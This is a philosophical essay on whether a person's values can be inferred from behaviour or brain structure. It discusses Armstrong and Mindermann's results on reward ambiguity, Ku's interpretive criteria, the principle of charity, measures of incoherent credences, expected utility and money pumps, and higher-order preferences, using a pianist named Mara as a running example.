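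Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that *any* reward function is compatible with *any* policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns Mara's policy works for every reward function. They distinguish this from two more familiar ambiguities. The first is harmless, since doubling all of someone's rewards doesn't change which actions are best. The second is that a perfectly rational person's choices in one environment can leave their rewards unclear, which you can address by watching them in other environments. More environments may not help when you don't know how rational the person is.

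Acting without knowing a person's rewards can lead to large *regret*, which is the difference between the best total reward available and the reward a policy actually gets. Suppose you have to choose for Mara on a single evening and have no idea what her rewards are. The worst mistake is to pick an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a regret of 2. If you toss a coin, your expected reward in that case is 0, so your regret is still 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general result of this kind from earlier work on corrupted rewards. Whatever policy you follow, your regret is at least half of the worst possible for some reward function.

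### Why simplicity doesn't break the tie

When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer simpler ones. Suppose the simplest planner-reward pair compatible with Mara's complete policy takes 10,000 bits to write down. If you add the instruction "apply the planner to the reward function", you have a program that outputs her policy.

You can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions. For the indifferent pair, you write a planner that always returns the policy and set every reward to 0. For the greedy pair, you assign reward 1 to the action the policy selects and 0 to all others, and write a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added. If the extra instructions for each pair take at most 100 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,100 bits.

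This is the argument for Proposition 7, which puts the degenerate pairs among the simplest pairs compatible with the policy. In general, if *K* is Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is the most that any of the conversions can add:

*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(simplest compatible pair) + *c*

The proposition holds for any "reasonable" language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c*-reasonable if none of the conversions adds more than *c* bits, and reasonable if that *c* seems low enough. They leave "low enough" to intuition, but in most programming languages a short loop can find the highest reward, so *c* should be low.

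You could get around the proposition with a language in which the single character 0 stands for the natural reading and every other pair has an extremely long code. But you would have to know the correct reading of Mara before you could design that language, so it can't help you find the reading. Dennett deals with a similar trick in a footnote. You could transmit one of his pictures by a name such as "F", which is much shorter than 900 bits, but a general system needs a name for every possible picture, and then the names are as long as the pictures.

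Proposition 8 covers the sign-flipped reading, which reverses all the rewards and also what the planner does with them. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. Reversing both again restores the original pair of planner and rewards, so each pair's shortest description is at most *c* bits longer than the other's. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

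The two readings may differ in length by a few bits, but this wouldn't tell us much, because the difference comes from the language's vocabulary and has nothing to do with Mara. The natural reading is a little shorter in a language with a built-in command for finding the highest number and none for finding the lowest, while the sign-flipped reading is a little shorter in a language with only the opposite command.

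### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann prove Propositions 7 and 8 for any language that meets their definition, but these propositions don't show that simplicity favours a degenerate reading over the natural one. If each extra bit halves a reading's prior probability, as in the example of piano music and disorder, a reading within 100 bits of the simplest pair can still be up to about 10³⁰ times less probable than that pair. So if the natural reading happened to be the simplest, a preference for simplicity might still select it over the degenerate ones.

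To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that a reasonable interpretation of a human is not close to the simplest one. They state this as Conjecture 9 and argue for it informally.

The argument for the conjecture starts with how much information a reasonable reading of a person's wants and biases must contain. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A full reading has to include how strong this effect is for that person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It has to do the same for every other bias. This doesn't establish the conjecture by itself, because the person's policy already contains a great deal of information about how they behave when anchored, and the conjecture depends on whether the reading needs information that isn't in the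 policy.

They argue that it does, because people's judgements about rationality vary in ways the policy doesn't determine. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in Allais's gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can affect how people assess their own values. So to specify one reading, you also have to specify whose judgement it reflects, and in what circumstances.

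This argument works if "reasonable" means "in line with human judgements", as Armstrong and Mindermann define it. It is less persuasive if there is a correct reading that people are bad at recognising. People disagreed for centuries about the motions of the planets, yet a short set of laws explained them. Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that philosophers and scientists have looked for a simple rule that infers what people want from their behaviour and haven't found one. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this is evidence, not proof.

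Ku is in effect trying to write such a rule. Hers takes a brain as input rather than a policy, so it could succeed even if Conjecture 9 is true. The conjecture is about what a short rule can get from the policy alone, and two brains with the same policy can work differently inside.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. The greedy reading is slow to run if its planner works out what the policy recommends again for each available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a planner can recognise rewards of this form and run the policy just once. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent reading, in which all the rewards are 0, while limiting the complexity of the planner favours the greedy one.

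Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but you can get around that by using one degenerate reading in some situations and another in the rest. Suppose we read Mara as greedy when she's rested and indifferent when she's tired. Her planner is then the same as in the natural reading, and the only difference is that practising when tired has a reward of 0 instead of 1. That reward is what we wanted to know, but her behaviour doesn't show it, because on both readings she ignores rewards when she's tired.

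A similar problem affects Oesterheld's method. He assumes that the chooser is approximately rational, which excludes choosers who aim for the lowest utility but not a chooser with the made-to-order goal "this exact brain exists". That chooser would be certain to pick Mara's brain, so the likelihood is 1. Oesterheld expects the prior to penalise such goals because they take so long to write down. But this one can be written by stating the goal of piano music, which takes 20 bits, and then specifying which of the brains suited to piano music is Mara's. A chooser who wanted piano music would pick her brain with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so an efficient code needs about 10 more bits. The made-to-order goal therefore takes about 30 bits plus a small fixed overhead, and its prior times its likelihood is nearly 2⁻³⁰, the value for piano music. As long as a program can compute the chooser's probabilities,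 the prior penalises the made-to-order goal only by that overhead, however well piano music explains the brain.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, assumptions about a person's rewards or rationality that observation alone can't supply. Engineers who train AI systems still have to make such assumptions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system learns a reward function from people's stated preferences between examples of behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that this always requires a model of how people form preferences, and that a poor model can produce a poor estimate of the reward. They tested whether they could influence people to express their preferences in ways that better fit the model. That may help engineers, but it wouldn't help Ku, who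 wants to know what people value without first changing how they express it.

### Does looking inside the brain help?

Ku compresses what goes on inside a brain, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions concern behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this difference matters and illustrate it with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and only one combination of cards would allow Bob to beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which means staying in and comparing hands. She may want to win money and expect to win, or she may want Bob to like her and call because she expects to lose.

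Suppose we can read Alice's algorithm. In one version, she works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it's over 50%. In another, she works it out from Bob's behaviour and calls if it's *under* 50%. Both versions call in this hand, but it seems clear that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

The same approach could help show what Mara values. Suppose one group of neurons encodes how much she values practising, and is active when she decides whether to practise, buy a concert ticket or move to a flat with thin walls. A description that mentions this group once and refers back to it is shorter than one that covers each decision separately, so compression favours an algorithm with a corresponding component. If the group's activity stays the same when she's tired, and tiredness only weakens its effect on what she does, that supports the natural reading that she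 values practising just as much. If tiredness reduces the activity itself, she may value practising less in the evenings. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so Ku gains a lot by looking at her neurons as well.

A commenter on *Learning human preferences*, another of Armstrong's posts, defends compression with a similar argument about ice hockey. When the teams switch ends for the second period, nearly all the players' movements change. If your description of the game separates what each team wants from how it plays, you only have to change which goal each team is attacking. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a description most may not be the one between preferences and everything else. He agreed the question was worth investigating empirically.

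His post separates three levels of knowledge about an agent: its behaviour, its algorithm, and its algorithm with correct labels for the parts, such as "beliefs" and "preferences". He thinks simplicity is very effective for inferring an algorithm from behaviour, but not for inferring the labels from the algorithm. You could label almost the whole algorithm "action selector" and reduce the beliefs and preferences to channels that pass information along. This labelling applies the indifferent reading to the agent's internal parts, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because you don't have to say where one large part ends and the next begins.

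The sign-flipped reading is possible here too. Suppose the neurons for practising fire 8 times a second, the neurons for scrolling fire 3 times a second, and Mara's brain selects the action with the higher rate. We can translate the firing rates as utilities of 8 and 3 and say that she maximises utility, or as −8 and −3 and say that she *minimises* it. Both translations predict that she'll practise. If a drug reduces the rate for practising to 2, her brain selects scrolling, and both translations predict this too, because scrolling has the higher utility when the values are 2 and 3 and the lower utility when they are −2 and −3.

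The translations agree in the same way for every other pair of firing rates. They match the same neurons to the same parts of the algorithm, give the right results under every intervention, and differ in length by a few symbols at most. So neither compression nor Ku's implementation condition, even in its stricter versions, can distinguish them. The gate that computes both AND and OR raises the same problem.

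A more complex brain may leave less freedom in interpreting what a person values. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong considers a part of Alice's algorithm that outputs a higher number when Bob seems confident. The number might represent the strength of Bob's hand. But if Alice thinks he's a bluffer, a high number might represent a weak hand, and then code that looks meant to win is really meant to lose. Armstrong suggests checking how the number changes with experience. If a certain expression on Bob's face produces a higher number after it has turned out to accompany good cards, the number is more plausibly an estimate of how good his cards are.

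He also imagines Alice playing *Codenames*, a game in which her partner, Bob, gives a one-word clue and she guesses which word he has in mind. Bob says "aquatic" and means "dolphin", but Alice guesses "New York" because it's on the coast. Her model of how Bob associates words is bad, and gets worse with every round. Taken alone, it could equally be called a model of what Bob *doesn't* mean. But if it belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, we can say that she's trying to understand him and failing.

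These connections help to establish what a part of the brain is about, but it's less clear that they can establish whether a high firing rate means that something is good or bad. If enjoying a practice session raises the rate for practising, then in the minimiser's translation, enjoyment *lowers* the utility of practising. If a high rate makes Mara smile at the thought of the piano, then in that translation she smiles at the thought of things with low utility. A second minus sign can cancel the first wherever the firing rate affects something or something affects it. The translation sounds more and more perverse, but it doesn't get much longer, because one instruction can reverse all the signs at once.

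It sounds perverse because we already have views about how smiling and enjoyment relate to what people want. Armstrong's solution is to include such views as explicit assumptions. *Learning human preferences* suggests assuming that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, which would help distinguish the two. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* proposes using people's internal models of themselves and one another, which they use to make judgments. It treats regret as especially useful evidence because regret shows a mismatch between what someone expected and what happened. If Mara regrets an evening on her phone, that may tell us that the evening went badly by her own standards. Armstrong calls the problem of inferring people's values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", since humans make similar assumptions when they interpret each other.

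A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that people's assumptions are no easier to identify than their preferences. Armstrong agreed, but didn't think identifying either was hopeless. He proposed looking for places where a brain models a situation and labels some outcomes as better than others. The commenter answered that you still need to know which labels belong to the person. When Mara imagines how much her neighbour enjoys his phone, her brain contains a model of him with its own labels, and those labels aren't her values.

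Ku could exclude the sign-flipped reading by defining a decision algorithm as one that chooses the option with the *highest* expected utility, so that a minimiser doesn't qualify. This is a good rule, but it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, and it doesn't come from compression. It also needs exceptions. If Mara always chose the option with the highest expected utility for her, she could never give way when she was tired, so the rule would exclude the natural reading too. Ku therefore has to let the algorithm sometimes choose an option with lower expected utility, and the length of the description doesn't determine how often.

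## What do coherence and rationality add to the interpretation?

Ku's criteria of probabilistic coherence and instrumental rationality are normative assumptions too. Philosophers had been defending similar assumptions for decades under the name "charity".

### Charity before Ku

Suppose a stranger looks at Mara's piano and says a word you don't know. The word may mean "piano", but if he has mistaken the piano for a desk, it may mean "desk". You need to know his beliefs to work out what he means, but his words are most of your evidence about his beliefs. Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter therefore has to work out both at once, much as decision theorists work out credences and utilities together from choices. Davidson's principle of charity makes this possible. The interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right,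 and so probably recognizes the piano.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objected that this proves too much. If interpretation guaranteed that people's beliefs were mostly true, nobody could raise the traditional doubts about whether there is an external world or whether other people have minds. People do raise them, so something must be wrong with the principle.

Lewis (1974) set a problem very close to Ku's in *Radical Interpretation*. He supposes that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his history and what would have happened to his particles in other circumstances. He then asks what we could work out from these facts about what Karl believes, wants and means. Under Lewis's version of charity, we attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that we would have in his place, assuming that he learns from evidence as we do and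 shares our basic values. Lewis's "rationalization principle" adds that Karl's behaviour should maximise his utility, given the beliefs and desires we attribute to him. If Karl's arm goes up, for example, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea.

Ku keeps something like the rationalization principle but doesn't require Mara to resemble her interpreter. Coherence and instrumental rationality concern how a person's attitudes fit with one another and with her decisions. McGinn's objection doesn't apply to Ku, because someone who dreams all her life can have perfectly coherent credences that are nearly all false.

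The drawback is that Ku's charity rules out less than Lewis's. A reading on which Mara believes that spies have bugged her piano and wants to keep them entertained could be just as coherent as one on which she likes music. Lewis can reject it because we wouldn't believe or want such things in her place, whereas Ku can reject it only if it compresses Mara's brain badly. But Ku can't easily borrow Lewis's principle, because she allows that Mara and her neighbour ought to value different things. If we interpret both of them by assuming that they share *our* basic values, we have partly decided what they ought to value before examining them.

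### How incoherent is Mara?

Suppose Mara is 0.7 confident that she'll practise tomorrow and 0.5 confident that she won't. These credences add up to 1.2, but they should add up to 1.

Decision theorists often treat a credence as the price at which a person would consider a bet fair. Mara would pay $0.70 for a bet that pays $1 if she practises, and $0.50 for a bet that pays $1 if she doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever she does tomorrow, so she is certain to lose $0.20. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. Bruno de Finetti showed that a person is open to a Dutch book exactly when their credences are incoherent. The loss matters even if nobody offers Mara the bets, because it shows that she values the same prospects in two incompatible ways.

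Ku needs to know *how* incoherent a reading makes Mara, because no realistic reading will make her perfectly coherent. The size of the loss alone can't measure this, since doubling the bets doubles the loss without changing her credences. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) divide the loss by the size of the bets, and consider six ways to measure that size. Dividing by the sum of the two $1 stakes gives Mara a rate of incoherence of 0.2/2 = 0.1. Dividing by only the largest stake gives 0.2, and dividing by the sum of the most she could lose on each bet ($1.20) gives about 0.17.

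You can also measure how far her credences are from the nearest coherent ones. If *p* is the new credence that she'll practise, the squared distance is:

(*p* − 0.7)² + ((1 − *p*) − 0.5)²

This is smallest at *p* = 0.6, so the nearest coherent credences are 0.6 and 0.4, at a squared distance of 0.02. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, prefer to add up the absolute changes, because the total equals the most a person can be certain to lose when no stake exceeds $1. For Mara that is 0.2. But on this measure no single coherent pair is nearest to hers, since 0.7 and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and every coherent pair in between are equally close.

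This matters because the measures don't always agree about who is more incoherent. Suppose Mara's neighbour is coherent except about four unrelated questions, and gives 0.65 to "yes" and 0.5 to "no" on each.

| Measure | Mara | Neighbour | More incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss divided by the sum of the stakes | 0.1 | 0.075 | Mara |
| Certain loss divided by the largest stake | 0.2 | 0.6 | Neighbour |
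| Squared distance to the nearest coherent credences | 0.02 | 0.045 | Neighbour |
| Smallest possible value for the largest change to any one credence | 0.1 | 0.075 | Mara |

Dividing by the sum of the stakes hides how widespread the neighbour's problem is, because four Dutch books lose him four times as much as one but also have four times the stakes. Some of a person's credences can also have no effect on this measure. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, someone will pay 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 for bets on three possibilities, exactly one of which will happen. Betting with him on all three gives a rate of 0.2, while leaving out the first gives 0.25. His score is the higher figure, so his credence in the first possibility doesn't affect it.

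The same problem arises for Ku, who has to compare different readings of one brain. If one reading of Mara attributes a single large inconsistency to her and another attributes many small ones, the choice of measure determines which reading is more charitable. Measures of total loss also tend to penalise readings that attribute many credences to her, because each additional credence can add to the total.

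### Fitting the credences to the rest of Mara's mind

According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the credences also have to cohere with the causal models the brain represents. Suppose Mara thinks she'll practise tomorrow if and only if she sleeps well tonight, and is 0.7 confident that she'll sleep well. This model fits her credence of 0.7 that she'll practise, but not her credence of 0.5 that she won't. A reading that gives her 0.7 and 0.3 is therefore more coherent than one that gives her 0.6 and 0.4, although both pairs add up to 1.

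In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek uses a similar case to argue that becoming less exposed to Dutch books doesn't always make credences better at guiding action. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but his credences are 0.2 in heads and only 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. He must choose between a bet that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Using his credence of 0.2 in heads, he picks the second bet, which is correct given the coin's real chances (an average of 4.6 rather than 3.8). If he moves to the coherent credences, he picks the first.

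Konek points out that conspiracy theorists and expert forecasters may both be perfectly coherent. For Ku, this means that a good coherence score is weak evidence that a reading gets Mara's beliefs right. The evidence becomes stronger as the reading covers more of her mind, because her credences then have to fit more of her other beliefs.

A decision algorithm also includes rules for changing credences, and a charitable reading should make those rules sensible too. The standard rule, conditionalization, assumes that a person starts out coherent. De Bona and Staffel extend it to people who don't. Suppose Jane and Clara both give 0.4 to "A and B", 0.4 to "B but not A", and 0.9 to B, although coherence requires 0.8. If B turns out to be true, Jane plans to be 0.5 confident in A, and Clara 0.3. Both would then be coherent about A, but Jane's plan fits their starting credences better, since both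 women considered the two cases equally likely. De Bona and Staffel propose that people should plan to update in whatever way adds least to the losses they already face. An interpreter could use this to prefer Jane's rule to Clara's without assuming that either woman started out coherent.

### Which readings of Mara does charity remove?

Rationality seems a promising way to choose among the five readings of Mara's evenings, since under some of them she chooses terribly. We can measure how badly she chooses by her regret, the gap between the best reward available to her and the reward she gets. The table gives her regret for a good week, with five rested evenings and two tired ones, and for a bad week, with two rested evenings and five tired ones.

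| Reading | Each rested evening | Each tired evening | Good week | Bad week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Sign-flipped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The anti-greedy reading does worst in every week, so charity removes it. If Mara is rested more often than she is tired, charity also removes the sign-flipped reading, on which she hates practising and makes herself do it. But the indifferent and greedy readings do better than the natural one because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, they have no regret. Mara can't fail to get what she wants if she wants nothing, or if she wants to do exactly what she does.

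Moreover, in a bad week the sign-flipped reading has less regret than the natural one. It seems wrong that losing sleep could make it more charitable to say that Mara hates the piano. This happens because regret measures how well things turn out by the person's own standards, which depends partly on luck. On the sign-flipped reading, Mara chooses the worst option whenever her wants influence her choice at all, and her regret is low only because tiredness keeps preventing her from choosing.

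A better test would measure how well Mara's way of choosing would serve *other* wants. Suppose we toss a coin to decide whether practising or scrolling is worth 1 to her, with the other worth 0, and keep the planner from each reading fixed. On the natural reading, her average regret is 0 on rested evenings and 0.5 on tired ones. On the indifferent reading, it's 0.5 on every evening, because her choices don't depend on what she wants. On the sign-flipped reading, it's 1 on rested evenings and 0.5 on tired ones. The natural reading now beats both, however badly she sleeps. Ku can apply a test like this because she has a causal model of the brain and can work out what would happen if the state that stands for a want were different. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't apply it, because the observer knows only Mara's behaviour.

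The greedy reading passes this test perfectly. A person who always takes the option with the highest reward does well whatever her rewards are.

Ku can still appeal to ambition and compression. Ambition, the requirement to explain as much of the brain's behaviour as possible, stops an interpreter from choosing a tiny algorithm that is perfectly coherent and rational because it covers only, say, Mara's preference for tea over coffee. Its effect on the indifferent reading depends on what counts as an explanation. That reading explains all of Mara's evenings if a rule such as "scroll when tired" counts because it's part of the algorithm, but none of them if her choices have to follow from her credences and utilities. Ku needs the stricter standard, which also fits her reason for attributing beliefs and desires in the first place.

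But on the stricter interpretation, ambition favours the greedy reading over the natural one, because the greedy reading explains the tired evenings by what Mara wants instead of treating them as lapses. So only compression can remove the greedy reading, and only if her brain encodes a stable value for practising, which tiredness overrides. If her brain contains nothing like this, the greedy reading may be true.

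Her higher-order decisions might also help, since Ku wants the algorithm to be rational at that level too. Suppose Mara locks her phone in a drawer and takes a course on breaking habits. This makes sense if she values practising and wants to stop giving in. The greedy reading can accommodate it by adding a reward for taking courses, but each such addition makes the reading longer.

### How much charity is the right amount?

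*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that any behaviour would trivially confirm Lewis's two principles. If an interpreter can adjust Karl's desires until everything he does is rational, calling him rational is uninformative. An interpreter who is too charitable will never find that anyone has made a mistake, while one who is not charitable enough cannot treat anything a person does as evidence of what she wants, and so has no reason to see her as an agent.

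A standard model of imperfect choice makes this trade-off precise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the most common model of its kind in machine learning:

P(option) ∝ exp(*β* × expected utility of the option)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *β* measures how rational the person is. Suppose practising is worth 1 more to Mara than scrolling. If *β* is 0, she practises on half of evenings, whatever she wants. If *β* is 2, she practises on 88% of evenings. If *β* is 10, she scrolls about once in 22,000 evenings. An interpreter who is sure that *β* is 10 and sees her scroll twice in a week will therefore conclude that she wanted to scroll.

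No setting of *β* produces the natural reading. Suppose she practises on 12% of tired evenings. If she prefers practising, random error can reduce her rate to 50% but never below it, unless *β* is negative, which would mean she tends to choose what she wants less. Under a model that allows only random errors, her choices therefore imply that she'd rather scroll when she's tired. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general point that people depart from rationality systematically, which noise doesn't capture.

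They suggest assuming instead that people are *resource-rational*, meaning that they make good use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. If Mara falls back on her phone because planning an evening is hard when she's tired, then we should expect such lapses from a person with a limited brain who values practising. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "forgiving" standard and would give more weight to choices that people make after longer thought. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, had made a related proposal about translation, that interpreters should attribute beliefs and practices they can *explain*. He thought charity was a special case of this. On his view, a mistake counts against an interpretation only if nobody can explain why the person would make it.

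We can also use resource rationality to excuse too much. If we can assume that thinking takes as much effort as we like, we can explain any failure as a sensible way to save effort. Ortega, Braun and colleagues develop a theory of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), and acknowledge that you can always construct an objective for which a given policy is optimal. But Ku's causal model includes how much time and energy Mara's brain uses to reach a decision, so she could measure that effort instead of choosing a value to fit the behaviour.

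### What could fix the weights?

Even with a good measure of each criterion, Ku has to decide how much each one counts. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* asks for the algorithm that "best satisfies" the criteria but gives no weights. Suppose the natural reading saves 1,000 bits and has a regret of 2 a week, while the greedy reading saves 940 bits and has a regret of 0. If we score them by bits saved minus *w* times regret, the natural reading scores higher only when *w* is below 30. These numbers are invented, but any scoring rule of this form has such a threshold. Whether Mara ought to value practising when she's tired would then depend on the value of *w*, which nobody has justified.

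Measuring everything in bits wouldn't let us avoid the choice. Irrationality already makes the description longer, because an algorithm that predicts practising has to list Mara's lapses as corrections. But the length of the description can't rule out the sign-flipped reading, so Ku still needs a separate preference for rationality.

We could also tune the weights until they give the right answers in cases where we're confident, such as the man who locks himself out of his flat without wanting to. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about one another's irrationality, and conclude that humans must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Tuned weights would capture some of those assumptions. They would also make the facts about Mara's values depend on what other people find reasonable, and people disagree about the cases where the weights matter most.

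Lewis offers a third possibility. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he admits that he had posed the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only being of his kind. If we interpret all human brains together, we have to describe the effects of tiredness only once. Suppose this description takes 200 of the bits in the natural reading. Shared among millions of people, it adds almost nothing per person, so the natural reading's lead over the greedy one grows from 60 bits to nearly 260 for each person, and the threshold for *w* rises from 30 to nearly 130. The greedy reading gains much less from sharing, because each person needs their own list of what they want in each condition. Sharing doesn't determine *w*, but it makes the answer less sensitive to the value of *w*.

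I don't think Ku's criteria will remove that sensitivity completely. W. V. Quine and Davidson accepted this about interpretation in general, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes them as concluding that no assignment of meanings and beliefs is uniquely correct. Ku could accept a modest version of this, on which Mara definitely has the values that every reasonable weighting attributes to her, and it is indeterminate whether she has any others. The definition would then sometimes give no answer, which is a smaller problem than giving an arbitrary one.

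### Is expected utility the right standard?

So far, being instrumentally rational has meant maximising expected utility. If that's the wrong standard, charity will systematically misread people who are choosing well.

Allais's gambles show how this could happen. An interpreter who insists on expected utility can say that people who show Allais's pattern are making a mistake. Or the interpreter can describe the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may feel much worse than winning nothing in a draw that you'd probably have lost anyway. Let $2,500 have utility 1, $2,400 have utility 0.96 and ordinary bad luck have utility 0. If winning nothing after giving up certain money has utility −0.5, then:

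- in the original offer, the tickets on which the options differ are worth 0.34 × 0.96 = 0.326 with the certain money and 0.33 × 1 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.325 with the draw
- in the changed offer, the 34 tickets for $2,400 are worth 0.326 and the 33 tickets for $2,500 are worth 0.33.

Both of the usual choices now maximise expected utility. This interpretation may be right for people who would be tormented by regret. But an interpreter who can distinguish outcomes as finely as they like can make anyone count as rational, since, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, even something that does nothing counts as maximising some utility function. And if a person cares about certainty but would feel no special regret, the interpreter has saved the theory by attributing to them a desire they don't have.

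The main defence of expected utility is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose Mara prefers Bach to Chopin, Chopin to Satie and Satie to Bach, and owns a book of Bach. She'll pay $1 to swap it for the Satie, $1 to swap that for the Chopin, and $1 to swap that for the Bach. She ends up with the book she started with and $3 less. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*.

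A similar trick works on some people with Allais's preferences. Someone has 34 tickets out of 100 that each pay $2,400 if drawn, and pays $1 to swap them for a deal in which 33 of them pay $2,500 and the other pays nothing. The organiser then announces that the winning ticket is one of the original 34. If she'd now rather have $2,400 for certain than a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, she pays another $1 to swap back. Whichever ticket wins, she ends up with what she would have had without swapping, minus her payments. She has to change something to avoid this loss, but it needn't be her attitude to certainty. She can decide in advance to keep the $2,500 tickets and stick to it, or foresee that she'll change her mind and refuse the first swap.

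Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focus on a different assumption, *completeness*, which says that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose Mara can take up a place at a distant conservatory with a $500 grant, or stay near her sick mother. She may be unable to say that either is better, but it doesn't follow that they're equally good. If they were equally good, losing the grant would make the conservatory worse than staying, yet she might find the choice just as hard without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people have gaps like this in their preferences.

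The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that such gaps also expose people to a money pump. Suppose Mara has the place with the grant. She doesn't prefer it to staying, so she may swap it for staying. She doesn't prefer staying to the place without the grant, so she may swap again, and she ends up with the same place and $500 less. Gustafsson uses completeness to derive the other requirements of expected utility theory, so his case for them also depends on this argument.

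Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that Mara can make it a rule never to accept anything worse than an option she has already turned down, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues endorse this reply. She gave up the place with the grant, so she won't accept the place without it. She keeps the gap in her preferences, and nobody can pump money out of her.

The dispute then comes down to whether a rational choice can depend on the past. Gustafsson assumes that it depends only on the options still ahead. When Mara faces the last swap, the grant is gone, and on his view it can't be relevant that she once had it. But people often do take account of what they've turned down, and if doing so protects Mara from a certain loss, it's hard to see why it would be irrational. I find the reply persuasive. (Thornley himself takes no position on whether rationality requires completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues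 go further than he does and deny that it does.)

This matters for Ku because she looks for a single utility function, and a person with gaps in their preferences doesn't have one. Such a person has something closer to a set of utility functions, each of which fills the gaps differently. An interpretation that rewards agreement with one function will attribute to Mara a preference between her mother and the conservatory before she has formed one.

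Expected utility is also too demanding a standard for anything with a brain's limited computing power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no practical procedure can make choices that satisfy the axioms while maximising the function. Ku's unlimited computer could work out what Mara should do, but Mara's brain can't. It would therefore be uncharitable, in the ordinary sense, to revise the desires we attribute to her every time she falls short.

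Ku could respond by replacing expected utility with a looser standard that allows gaps, a concern for certainty and limited effort. Her criteria come in degrees, so her method would still work. But each relaxation permits more interpretations of Mara, and someone has to decide which relaxations are reasonable. Ku would presumably want Mara to decide, by Mara's own standards for how to decide. An interpreter can't consult those standards yet, because they are part of what the interpretation is supposed to find.

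## How can a person's own standards decide what they should value?

Suppose Ku's interpreter has found both Mara's first-order utility function, which ranks outcomes, and her higher-order one, which ranks ways of valuing and deciding. Under Ku's definition, the higher-order function determines what Mara should value.

Mara's first-order utility function can rank changes to itself, because different values would lead to different outcomes, but it nearly always ranks staying the same highest. If she cared only about quiet evenings, coming to love the piano would leave her with fewer of them, so she would consider it a change for the worse. To have grounds for revising her values, she needs a way of assessing them that doesn't simply apply them again.

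### Wanting to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes three addicts who crave the same drug but differ in their attitudes to the craving. One hates it and wants to act on his desire to stay clean instead. Another is glad of his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. The third acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which that is. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, and thinks that caring about which of your desires move you is essential to being a person.

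Frankfurt also imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what craving feels like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. Mara's wish to care more about practising would be similar if she wanted to feel what musicians feel without practising more.

Richard Jeffrey brought the idea into decision theory in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). In his version of the theory, people have preferences between propositions, and "Mara prefers practising to scrolling" is a proposition like any other. So she can have preferences about it too. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", we can describe a tired Mara like this:

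scrolling ≻ practising

(practising ≻ scrolling) ≻ (scrolling ≻ practising)

The two lines don't contradict each other, because the first compares two ways of spending an evening and the second compares two ways Mara could be. Ku's higher-order utility function also assigns numbers, so it can represent how much better one set of values is than another.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposes that valuing something means desiring to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He considers conditions ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Mara would have to imagine a life with music as vividly as she could, and then see whether she wanted to want it.

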